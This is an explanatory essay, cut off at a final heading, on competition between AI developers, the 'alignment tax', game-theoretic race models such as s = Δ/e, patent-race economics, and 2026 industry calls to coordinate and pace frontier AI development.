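# Racing, the cost of AI safety, and the case for coordination before alignment

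## The argument and its terms

Competition between developers of artificial intelligence (AI) is a central subject of AI strategy, the study of how companies and governments should handle AI. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable systems, and each spends heavily to stay ahead of the others. Governments compete too. Making a system safe takes additional work, much of it on alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what people want, including in situations nobody has tested. Some strategists argue that competitors cannot do enough of this work while they race each other, so someone has to restrain the race before alignment can be done properly. Their argument has five steps.

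1. Arriving first is worth a great deal.
2. Adequate safety costs speed or performance.
3. That cost exceeds what one competitor can pay alone.
4. Rivals will not pay it unprompted.
5. So companies or governments must restrain competition before anyone can do adequate alignment work.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical claims. Either could turn out to be false, and market history and engineering experience are relevant evidence. Step 3 is also empirical, but it compares the cost of safety with what a competitor can bear, which depends partly on how far ahead the competitor is and how much it minds losing. Step 4 is a strategic claim about what each competitor does given what it expects from the others. It can fail even if steps 1 to 3 hold, for example if every rival fears the same disaster enough to slow down on its own.

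Step 5, the conclusion, claims both that competitors need to coordinate and that coordination has to come before the alignment work. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. They might think, for instance, that nobody can write a workable limit on AI systems until alignment researchers know what to measure.

### The terms in an everyday case

Suppose two builders are putting up hotels on the same new stretch of coast. Whoever opens first will sign the tour operators for years ahead, so each week one builder gains hurts the other. This is a race, meaning a competition in which arriving first brings a large extra reward, so each competitor's speed hurts the others. Sprinklers and fire doors would cost some money, take up a few rooms' worth of space and add three months to the work. The builder's safety tax is this extra money, space and time, compared with building the same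 hotel without those features. The alignment tax is the corresponding difference between building an AI system with alignment and building the same system without it.

One builder has a one-month lead over the other. If it spends three months fitting sprinklers without a promise that the other builder will do the same, it shows unilateral restraint, and it opens two months after its rival if the rival skips them. A building code that requires sprinklers in every hotel is a common rule. Under the code, both hotels open three months later, in the same order as before, and neither builder loses the tour operators by being careful.

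With a four-month lead, the front-runner could have fitted the sprinklers and still opened first, whether or not the building code required them. Step 3 depends on comparing the lead with the time that safety work takes. The example is incomplete, because a hotel fire harms the careless owner and the guests, while the disasters that worry AI strategists would also harm the careful competitor.

### What the tax includes

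In *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for alignment researchers), markovial applies the term to extra developer time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money, and calls a purely financial reading misleading. The entry describes two extremes. With "No Tax", an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With "Max Tax", aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, so the only choices are an unaligned system or none. markovial expects the truth to lie between the two.

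Some people use the term more narrowly. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* defines it as a loss in a system's capabilities, which leaves out the time spent on alignment. A company could spend six months aligning a model that then does as well as an unaligned one on every test. The model would have no alignment tax in the narrow sense, but in a race the six-month delay may be the biggest disadvantage of aligning it.

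The claim that safety takes extra time is older than the name for it. In *Aligning adds time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, estimated how much. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner and builds an unaligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project will normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. It would then take at least eighteen months if the reckless project took one year, and at least eight years if the reckless project took six.

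His evidence is mostly analogy. Engineers test a space probe extensively because they cannot repair it after launch. NASA has produced almost bug-free code at a hundred times the usual cost per line. Surgeons would work faster if they were operating on large plants and it were acceptable to kill a tenth of them. He also lists delays peculiar to AI, such as building separate parts to monitor the system, or routing every major action past a human being, whose speed then limits the whole process.

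The analogies support the claim's direction much better than its figure. Nobody has run the two projects side by side, and Yudkowsky wrote before companies had today's language models to align. His standard of care is also low, since most people would refuse a project with a 25% chance of success, and meeting a stricter one would presumably take longer.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

Wiktionary traces the phrase "alignment tax" to an August 2019 talk in San Francisco by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having a competent one. He drew a map of the field for the talk, posted it as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), and distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax.

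There are two ways to deal with the extra cost of aligning an AI system. Companies and governments can accept the cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. Researchers can also reduce the cost, so that the aligned version of a system costs little more than the unaligned version, either by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by finding ways to align the kinds that companies already build.

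Coordination is a way to help pay the tax, meaning the cost of making AI safe. Shah (2019), in *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, treats part of strategy and policy work as an effort to improve the world's ability to pay. He writes that better coordination often helps both with paying and with the separate task of handling AI's effects on the world. His example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI built in 2019. Concerns about publishing it helped researchers develop ways to detect machine-written text, which he counts as paying the tax, and coordinate on when to withhold a model, which he counts as handling the effects. An agreement between competitors to pay the tax does not by itself make a system safer, but it makes the cost bearable because everyone pays at once.

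The reducing side argues for the opposite order of work, and it has a good deal in its favour. If the alignment tax becomes low enough, each developer will adopt alignment for its own reasons, and nobody has to negotiate, inspect or punish. A published method also reaches developers who would never sign an agreement, including those in hostile countries. The tax only has to fall below what a competitor will accept unprompted, at which point step 3 is false and the conclusion no longer follows. If sprinklers took a week to fit, a builder with a month's lead could install them without a building code and still be ahead.

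Defenders of coordination can answer that somebody has to do this research first, and that a race uses up the time it needs. They can add that if one unaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, the tax must be low enough for the least patient competitor to accept, not just the average one. Still, the argument for coordination doesn't cover every case. At "No Tax", an agreement is unnecessary. At "Max Tax", an agreement to align systems would achieve nothing, and only an agreement not to build them would help. Restraining competition so that alignment can follow makes sense only if the tax is between these extremes, high enough to deter a competitor acting alone but low enough for all of them to accept together.

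### Safety as a collective action problem

The fullest early account of how competition affects safety is *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all then at OpenAI, a leading AI company. The paper starts from a definition that gives some content to the word "adequate" in step 2. A company develops a system responsibly if most people would find the risks tolerable, given how severe the harm could be, and would find the evidence behind the risk estimates acceptable. For irreversible catastrophes, the risk must be very low. The choice of standard matters a great deal, since a high enough bar makes almost any safety tax too large for a company to bear.

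Responsible development requires a company to spend money on data, testing and research. It can reduce a product's performance, as when a self-driving car has to drive more slowly. It can mean giving up revenue from a product the company decides not to build, such as some kinds of facial recognition. It can also delay a product, so that a competitor reaches the market first. The first to market may gain patents, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware and talent.

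When one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. Askell and colleagues take this "race to the bottom" from a formal model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Once all the companies have cut, they stand in roughly the order they would have had anyway, but their systems are more dangerous. In a bad case, even the winner gains little. Economists call this a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that it does better by defecting.

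Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. These forces are weaker in AI. Buyers can hardly judge how safe a system is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would exceed any company's ability to pay. The comparison also shows that a common rule need not be a treaty, since ordinary product regulation already helps prevent such races in other industries.

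The paper is more cautious about step 1 than many who cite the race argument. Companies that arrive later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for clearer regulation, and some business research holds that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If that is true of AI, companies gain less from speed and face less pressure to neglect safety. Competition may also continue indefinitely, in which case a company with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. Askell and colleagues describe their work as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios with at least a moderate advantage for the first mover. They also assume that companies are motivated only by profit, though they do not believe this. The paper therefore explains how steps 1 to 4 could fit together, but leaves open whether they are true of the actual industry.

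They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- Developers trust each other.
- They gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates alone loses little.
- A company that cheats on the others gains little.
- Everyone loses heavily if nobody cooperates.

Step 4 is most secure where these conditions are weakest. A company "cooperates" here if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety. It can still compete as hard as it likes in research, so cooperation requires less than an agreement to slow down.

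### The premise inside the industry

By 2026 the worry had spread well beyond three researchers. That July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement to the U.S. government. They wrote that their companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that society may need the option to gain more time. But they added that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration."

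In a single sentence, the signers ask the U.S. government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. Pacing here means deliberately slowing progress without halting it. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the letter did not ask anyone to pause or slow down yet, and that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the number of signatures had risen from 1,134 at the letter's launch on 28 July to more than 1,200 a day later.

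Senior people signed, among them the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who went on to call for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Some of the signers' personal comments are blunter than the common text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to begin designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). (A prisoner's dilemma is the textbook two-player version of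 a collective action problem.)

In June, Anthropic said that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange but would mainly change who leads, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the company also warned that a slowdown by some developers could reduce overall safety if less cautious ones carry on.

This is good evidence that people in the industry believe step 4. They know the pressure first-hand, and many help decide how their companies respond to it. It is weaker evidence that the step is true, because citing competitive pressure also excuses a company's own speed, and signing a request for future tools requires little sacrifice. The statement also doesn't commit its signers to the rest of the argument. They give no figure for the cost of safety, which step 3 needs, and they ask for the means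 to slow down without claiming that alignment work has to wait until those means exist.

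## How a race makes safety a losing choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) uses a small game-theory model to show how competition can lead a developer to accept a danger it could have avoided. Much of the later work on AI races extends or disputes this model. It is crude, but it gives a formula for how much safety a leading developer can maintain on its own without losing the race.

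### The model

Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI system. Each has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and hardware. Each also picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. The winning team's system works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

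A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works. It gets 0 if any team's system causes a disaster, which ruins every team equally. If a rival wins with a system that works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Enmity (e) is how much better winning is than losing, divided by how much better winning is than disaster. Suppose a company values winning at 10, losing to a safe rival at 6 and a disaster at −10. Winning beats losing by 4 and beats disaster by 20, so e is 0.2. If the company came to see disaster as −90, e would drop to 0.04, even though its feelings about its rival had not changed.

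The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own.

### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader is ahead of the next team by Δ and chooses a safety level s. The follower can win only by being more reckless, with a safety level just below s − Δ. If it does that, its expected payoff is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, because the leader's system works with probability s and the follower then gets 1 − e. The follower therefore prefers to undercut when

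s − Δ > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. A leader that chooses more safety than Δ/e gets overtaken, so in equilibrium it chooses

s = Δ/e,

or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader can sustain a safety level of only 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. If the leader tried 0.9 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.7, which is far better for the follower than the 0.18 it would expect from losing. If enmity is halved to 0.4 and the lead stays the same, the leader can sustain a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. At an enmity of 0.2, the same lead is enough for complete safety.

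This leaves both teams worse off. With enmity at 0.8, the leader expects 0.25 and the follower 0.05. If both chose complete safety, the leader would still win, and they would get 1 and 0.2, four times as much each. But the follower has no reason to choose complete safety. Once the leader has chosen it, the follower can cut its own safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect nearly 0.8 instead of 0.2. A rule that held both teams to complete safety would make both better off, including the one that loses the race, and this is the model's clearest support for the case for coordination.

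It also gives a way to state step 3 of the argument, that one competitor can't maintain adequate safety alone. The lead is measured in units of capability, and moving from no precautions to complete safety means giving up one unit. If people regard a safety level of 0.99 as adequate and the enmity is 0.8, the leader needs a lead of about 0.79 to reach that level, or roughly four fifths of the capability given up for complete safety.

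In this model, the leader's safety stops falling at Δ/e, which is zero only when the top two teams are exactly level, so "race to the bottom" exaggerates what happens.

The formula has only two terms, so a policy can help by widening the lead or lowering the enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studied a promise by every company to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. If the companies value the donations as much as their own profits, a pledge of half the prize halves the effective enmity. In the example above, it would cut the enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 and the chance of disaster from 75% to 50%. Companies would probably value the donations less than their own profits, and they would have to trust the winner to pay.

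### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. Their model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, teams differ a lot in capability, and cutting safety gives a team little advantage by comparison.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The paper describes this as close to the state of AI research at the time, when groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the expected gain is esε/µ. The cut also makes the team's system more dangerous by ε, but that matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss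 balance at s = µ/(en).

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risk than stronger ones.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Capability range and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
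|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Knowing about rivals raises the risk in the top row because two strong teams may discover that they are nearly equal in capability. Each could then win by being slightly more reckless, so the leader has to give up most of its safety. When teams know only their own capability, a strong team stays careful, and a reckless team wins only if all the teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare as µ grows.

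The paper's abstract states more simply that the more teams know, the greater the danger. The bottom row is an exception, and the body of the paper notes that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge where capability and enmity are both low. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as either, but a government can't arrange it, because a company that tests its own systems knows roughly how good they are.

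The finding also assumes that the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. A team's chance of winning rises smoothly with the gap between its score and its rival's, and a number m, called decisiveness, controls how steeply. At m = 6, a gap of 0.1 gives the higher-scoring team about a 65% chance. In the limit of infinite m, the higher-scoring team always wins and s = Δ/e holds exactly again. At lower values, a near-tie is less dangerous, because a small cut in safety no longer decides the race. In the case the paper plots, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above 6. As m falls towards zero, every team chooses complete safety.

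They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States pushed ahead quickly and in secret. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would explain the speed and secrecy on its own.

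### More competitors

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous both when teams know everything about each other and when they know nothing. With µ and e both at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83% under full knowledge and from 50% to 80% under no knowledge. Under full knowledge, the danger rises because the top two of five teams are usually closer together than two teams racing alone. With n teams, the average lead is µ/(n + 1), so it falls from a third to a sixth. Under no knowledge, the danger rises because each team is less likely to win and so worries less about the danger of its own system.

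When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44%. At µ = 5, the same change lowers it from 3% to about 1%, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to come first when there are more teams.

New teams in this model bring their own capability. In real industries, they also compete for the same chips and engineers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks.) When more companies split a fixed pool of resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its share to speed. The industry as a whole then moves faster and devotes less to safety.

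In their model, a company also expects to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, but companies race anyway because one that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe a rival caused. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

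The number of companies also determines whether it helps to give them more computing power or money. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They can still reduce the danger when there are few companies, because the companies spend some of them on safety, but they increase it in a crowded industry. A government that limits access to chips could therefore make a small industry less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, or fund a cautious public project. They also find that a company can gain by committing to caution if its rivals believe the commitment, because the rivals then slow down too.

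Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar result about the number of labs without assuming a fixed pool. Each lab in the model counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and that share shrinks as more labs join. So each lab needs a larger reduction in danger before it will accept another month of delay. In some versions of the model, each lab does less research when there are more labs, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

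Crowding makes a race more dangerous in three quite different models, which is some evidence that it does so in reality. None of the models includes what society might lose if one or two companies controlled the technology, so they don't show that merging companies would be a good policy overall.

### Races with many rounds

In the original model, each developer makes only one choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) spreads the race over many rounds. In each round, a player either follows safety precautions, at a cost, or ignores them and moves faster. Players share a small benefit every round from the products they have so far, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. An unsafe player risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. It also earns nothing in any round when others discover that it is unsafe.

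The players are 100 simulated developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculating an equilibrium. The simulation tracks which behaviour spreads.

Whether safety is a losing choice depends heavily on how long the race is. The table gives a player's average payoff per round, calculated from the paper's formulas. In these calculations, an unsafe player moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, has a 60% chance of a setback over the race, and has a 10% chance of discovery in each round. The final prize is 10,000, the benefit to share in each round is 4, and the precautions cost 1.

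| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Race of 100 rounds, player is safe | 51 | 0.84 |
| Race of 100 rounds, player is unsafe | 61 | 31 |
| Race of 1,000,000 rounds, player is safe | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Race of 1,000,000 rounds, player is unsafe | 0.87 | 0.80 |

In the short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. A player does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, even though two safe players get 51 each and two unsafe players get only 31. In the long race, the final prize adds almost nothing per round, so a player does better by protecting its steady income, and safety spreads without any rule requiring it.

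For short races, Han and his co-authors derive two thresholds for p, the chance of a setback, in terms of v, an unsafe player's speed relative to a safe player's. Two unsafe players finish v times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Universal safety is therefore better for the players if v(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the entire prize, which makes recklessness attractive at much higher levels of risk. Against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents, a safe player does better than an unsafe one only if p > 1 − 1/(3v).

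At a speed of 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, teams choose safety out of self-interest. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off if they all acted safely, but unsafe behaviour spreads, so a rule requiring safety would help them. This range widens with more than two teams, because at least one of them is more likely to be reckless and win.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm when the risk of a setback is below 33%, since everyone gains from speed. They also find that players are too careful in long races with a small risk. These conclusions are based only on the players' own earnings. If a setback also killed people who had no part in the race, a 30% chance of one would be intolerable, however much the players earned on average. The results still show that the argument for restraint applies only to some races, those in which the prize is large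 and close and the danger is serious but not enough to frighten the players into caution.

Any two players in this population are equally likely to meet. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put the same game on networks in which a few players compete with very many others while most compete with only a few. Unsafe behaviour became much less common in both short and long races. A regular grid, where every player has the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected companies.

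### What the results depend on

The formula s = Δ/e assumes a single decisive finish line. Without a large final prize, unsafe play stops spreading, as in the million-round race, and when luck matters enough, every team can choose complete safety. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) object that a single simultaneous choice leaves out what companies learn by watching each other. In their model, companies have no finish line and keep earning from the technology they have already built, so one can stop, let its rival see this, and hope that the rival stops too. *Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) belong to a newer group of models in which companies adjust their pace as the race goes on.

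Teams in the original 2013 model can also reduce their safety by any amount, which makes undercutting easy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead lets two states choose only between pausing and racing, and makes the winner uncertain. For some values, the game has two stable outcomes: both states pause, or both race. Each state prefers the joint pause but fears being the only one to pause, so confidence that its rival will pause matters more than penalties. The 2013 model already makes catastrophe worse than defeat whenever enmity is below 1, although the 2026 paper presents this as a further difference between the models.

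The model also assumes that each unit of safety takes away one unit of capability. If it took away only half a unit, a leader could have twice as much safety with the same lead, and if it took away none, the follower could not get ahead by cutting safety. The model keeps this rate constant, but in practice the first precautions may reduce capability only slightly and the last ones a great deal, in which case even nearly level teams would keep the first ones. The model's prediction of almost no safety in a close race would then be too pessimistic, though the leader might still fall well short of an adequate level.

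The 2013 model contains no customers. Customers who refused dangerous products would make recklessness expensive, as they do for drug companies. In the game of Han and colleagues, the closest equivalent is the chance that others discover a player is unsafe and reject its product for that round. Frequent discovery keeps players safe in long races, but in short races it barely matters and neither threshold includes it. Even with a 50% chance of discovery in every round, recklessness still dominates at a setback risk of 60%, because a lost round of sales is trivial compared with the final prize. Customers therefore weaken the argument mainly where companies expect to sell products for a long time. Gan also leaves customers out of the labs' payoffs, so that model can't show how much they would help.

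The original model is also too optimistic because it counts only the winner's safety, so a reckless team that loses does no harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, since competitors test dangerous systems during the race. Each team then gets less of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. If both teams' safety counts equally, neither team knows anything about capabilities, and enmity is 0.8, their safety falls to 60% of what it would be if only the winner's counted.

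A large lead may not reduce the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a country that is behind uses a risky technology before catching up only if it is both capable and highly hostile to the leader. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the model, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, which is the opposite of what s = Δ/e would suggest. People seem to behave similarly in the laboratory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

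Finally, nobody in the original model learns anything during the race. The risk depends only on the safety level the winner picked, so delaying every team by a year would not reduce it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lets safety knowledge grow during the race, at a fixed rate that the competitors can't change. In Gan's model, labs add to that knowledge through their own research. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been, so more time makes the labs safer, and a race leaves them less of it. Gan also shows that slower development only adds months of exposure if safety knowledge does not grow and the danger comes from having powerful systems in use. A shared slowdown is therefore worthwhile only if researchers learn enough during it to outweigh the risk from systems that already exist.

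## Fixed, running and delay costs of safety

In the 2013 race model, safety burdens developers only by reducing capability, at a constant rate. In practice, it burdens companies in several ways. A company might build a laboratory to test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, add a filter that checks every answer a model gives, or hold back a finished model for three months of tests. Even if these measures cost the same amount of money, they would have very different effects on the company's place in the race.

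The laboratory is a fixed cost, a one-off or budgeted expense that need not change when the company finishes a system. The filter is a running cost, which recurs each time someone uses the system, as extra computation, slower answers or wrongly refused requests. The three months of tests are a delay cost, the calendar time by which a safety measure postpones a system's training, use or release.

### How each cost reaches a competitor

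A fixed safety cost, such as building a laboratory, slows a company down only if it takes resources away from developing its model. A company that can raise as much money as it can usefully spend will build the laboratory, report a lower profit and finish its model no later than it otherwise would have. But if investors cap the budget, each dollar spent on the laboratory is a dollar less for training. And if chipmakers can't fill their orders, or only a few hundred people can do the work, even a rich company has to take chips or people away from other work to use them for safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model in which developers split their spending between safety and performance, so that more of one means less of the other. This model fits a company that is short of chips better than one that isn't.

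A running cost affects a company through the price and quality of its product. If a company charges a dollar for work that takes 60 cents of computation, it has 40 cents left for everything else, including research on the next model. A filter that adds a tenth to the computation costs 6 cents, which reduces the remainder by 15%. If computation had cost only 20 cents, the same filter would have reduced the remainder by 2.5%. The company can raise its price instead, but some customers will then go to a rival without the filter. Wrongly refused requests also drive customers away, though they don't appear in the accounts as a cost. Where a company's own researchers use its models to build better ones, a filter that slows the models also slows the research, so part of the running cost becomes delay.

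A delay for safety tests shortens a company's lead over its rivals, however much money the company has. The effect depends on what it postpones. If it postpones only the public release, it loses sales and users during the tests, but its researchers can keep working with the new model. If it also withholds the model from its researchers, its next model will be late too.

### What patent races show about paying up front and paying as you go

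Economists worked out decades ago that the form of a cost changes how companies race. Their subject was patents, where the first firm to make a discovery takes the whole prize. In Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm pays for all its research at the start. The payment x buys a success rate h, the chance per unit of time that the firm makes the discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. If V is the value of the prize, a the combined success rate of the rivals and r the interest rate, the firm expects a profit of

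V·h/(a + h + r) − x.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one thing. Their firms pay x continuously until somebody makes the discovery, and may also pay a fixed sum F at the start. Expected profit becomes

(V·h − x)/(a + h + r) − F.

This small change reverses one of Loury's main results. As rivals join, each firm spends less if firms pay up front, but more if they pay as they go. The table applies the two formulas to a prize of $100 million, with no interest and no fixed sum. In this example, quadrupling a firm's spending doubles its success rate, and $25 million ($25 million a year for firms that pay as they go) produces one discovery every two years on average.

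| Number of firms | Paying up front: each firm's outlay | Average wait for the discovery | Paying as they go: each firm's spending per year | Average wait for the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12.5 million | 17 months | $11.1 million | 18 months |
| 3 | $11.1 million | 12 months | $16.0 million | 10 months |
| 5 | $8.0 million | 8 months | $19.8 million | 5 months |

A firm that pays up front spends the same amount whoever wins. Its chance of winning is its share of the total success rate, a point that *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) uses to connect patent races with other contests. Every new rival shrinks that share, so each dollar earns less and the firm spends less. A firm that pays as it goes stops paying when anyone succeeds, so new rivals shorten the period over which it pays. They also weaken its reason to go slowly, because a firm that hurries gives up the profit it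 could have expected at its old pace, and more rivals make that profit smaller. In the example, each firm's average total spending falls from $16.7 million with two firms to $8.9 million with five, although its yearly spending nearly doubles.

In both models the discovery comes sooner when more firms compete. They disagree about whether each firm works harder.

The models are about research, but three things carry over to safety spending.

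The fixed sum F does not change how hard a firm works, because it lowers profit by the same amount at every level of effort. A firm could therefore spend F on a safety laboratory without changing its chance of winning, as long as F did not exceed its expected profit. In the example, each firm's expected profit is $33 million with two firms, $20 million with three and $11 million with five, so firms in a crowded race can afford less in fixed costs. A rule that imposes such costs can slow the race by causing some firms to leave. If a regulator required every firm to have a $15 million laboratory, two or three firms could each afford one, but five could not. Firms would leave until three remained, and the average wait would rise from about five months to ten.

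Safety spending that comes out of the research budget lowers a firm's chance of winning, and the proportional loss is larger when it has more rivals. If one firm moves a fifth of its yearly research spending to safety while the others carry on as before, its success rate falls by about 11%. Its chance of winning then drops from 50% to 47% with one rival, and from 20% to 18% with four.

When all five firms move a fifth of their spending, each still has a 20% chance of making the discovery first, but the discovery comes about three weeks later and each firm pays about $1 million more in total. Loury also found that, with the number of firms fixed, each spends more on research than is best for the group, because it ignores the losses its speed causes the others. Lee and Wilde did not list this among the conclusions that depend on how firms pay. So a rule that makes every firm divert some research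 money to safety reduces research spending that was already higher than was best for the firms as a group.

### Why a short delay can cost so much

Neither patent model can represent a delay cost properly. In both, a firm's past research has no effect on its current chance of success, so no firm can build a lead that it could lose through delay. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) pointed this out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* and built models in which experience accumulates.

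In the simplest version of the model, two firms do research at the same fixed pace, and a firm's success rate rises with the time it has spent. One firm started earlier. The prize is large enough to make research profitable for one firm, but both would lose money if both kept going until the discovery. The firm that started earlier will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. The other firm can foresee that it will have to quit then, so it quits at once, even if it is only slightly behind, and the leader continues alone.

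This would make delay extremely damaging to the leader. If a leader with no competition stopped for slightly longer than its lead, it would fall behind its rival and have no reason to continue. AI companies don't behave this way, since several of them keep spending heavily while they are behind. Fudenberg and colleagues give two reasons why a follower might do so. Research may go through stages, so that a lucky follower can finish one first and jump ahead. Or firms may see each other's progress only after a lag, which gives a follower time to catch up before the leader reacts. In either case, firms compete hard when they are nearly level, and the follower gives up only when it is far behind. Both reasons seem to apply to AI, where companies keep unfinished models secret and a new method can change the order. AI companies can also earn a good deal from coming second, unlike firms in a patent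 race.

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, found a similar pattern in a race won by the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead. Both firms work hardest when they are close, and both ease off once one has a lead. A leader that spends most of a comfortable lead on safety might then lose more of that lead than the safety work takes up, because its rival would start trying harder. But this depends on how the race is modeled. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, describes simulations by Doraszelski in which the follower works harder to catch up and the leader relies on what it already knows. In that case the rival is already working hard, so a pause would provoke less of a reaction.

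### Converting computing power into months

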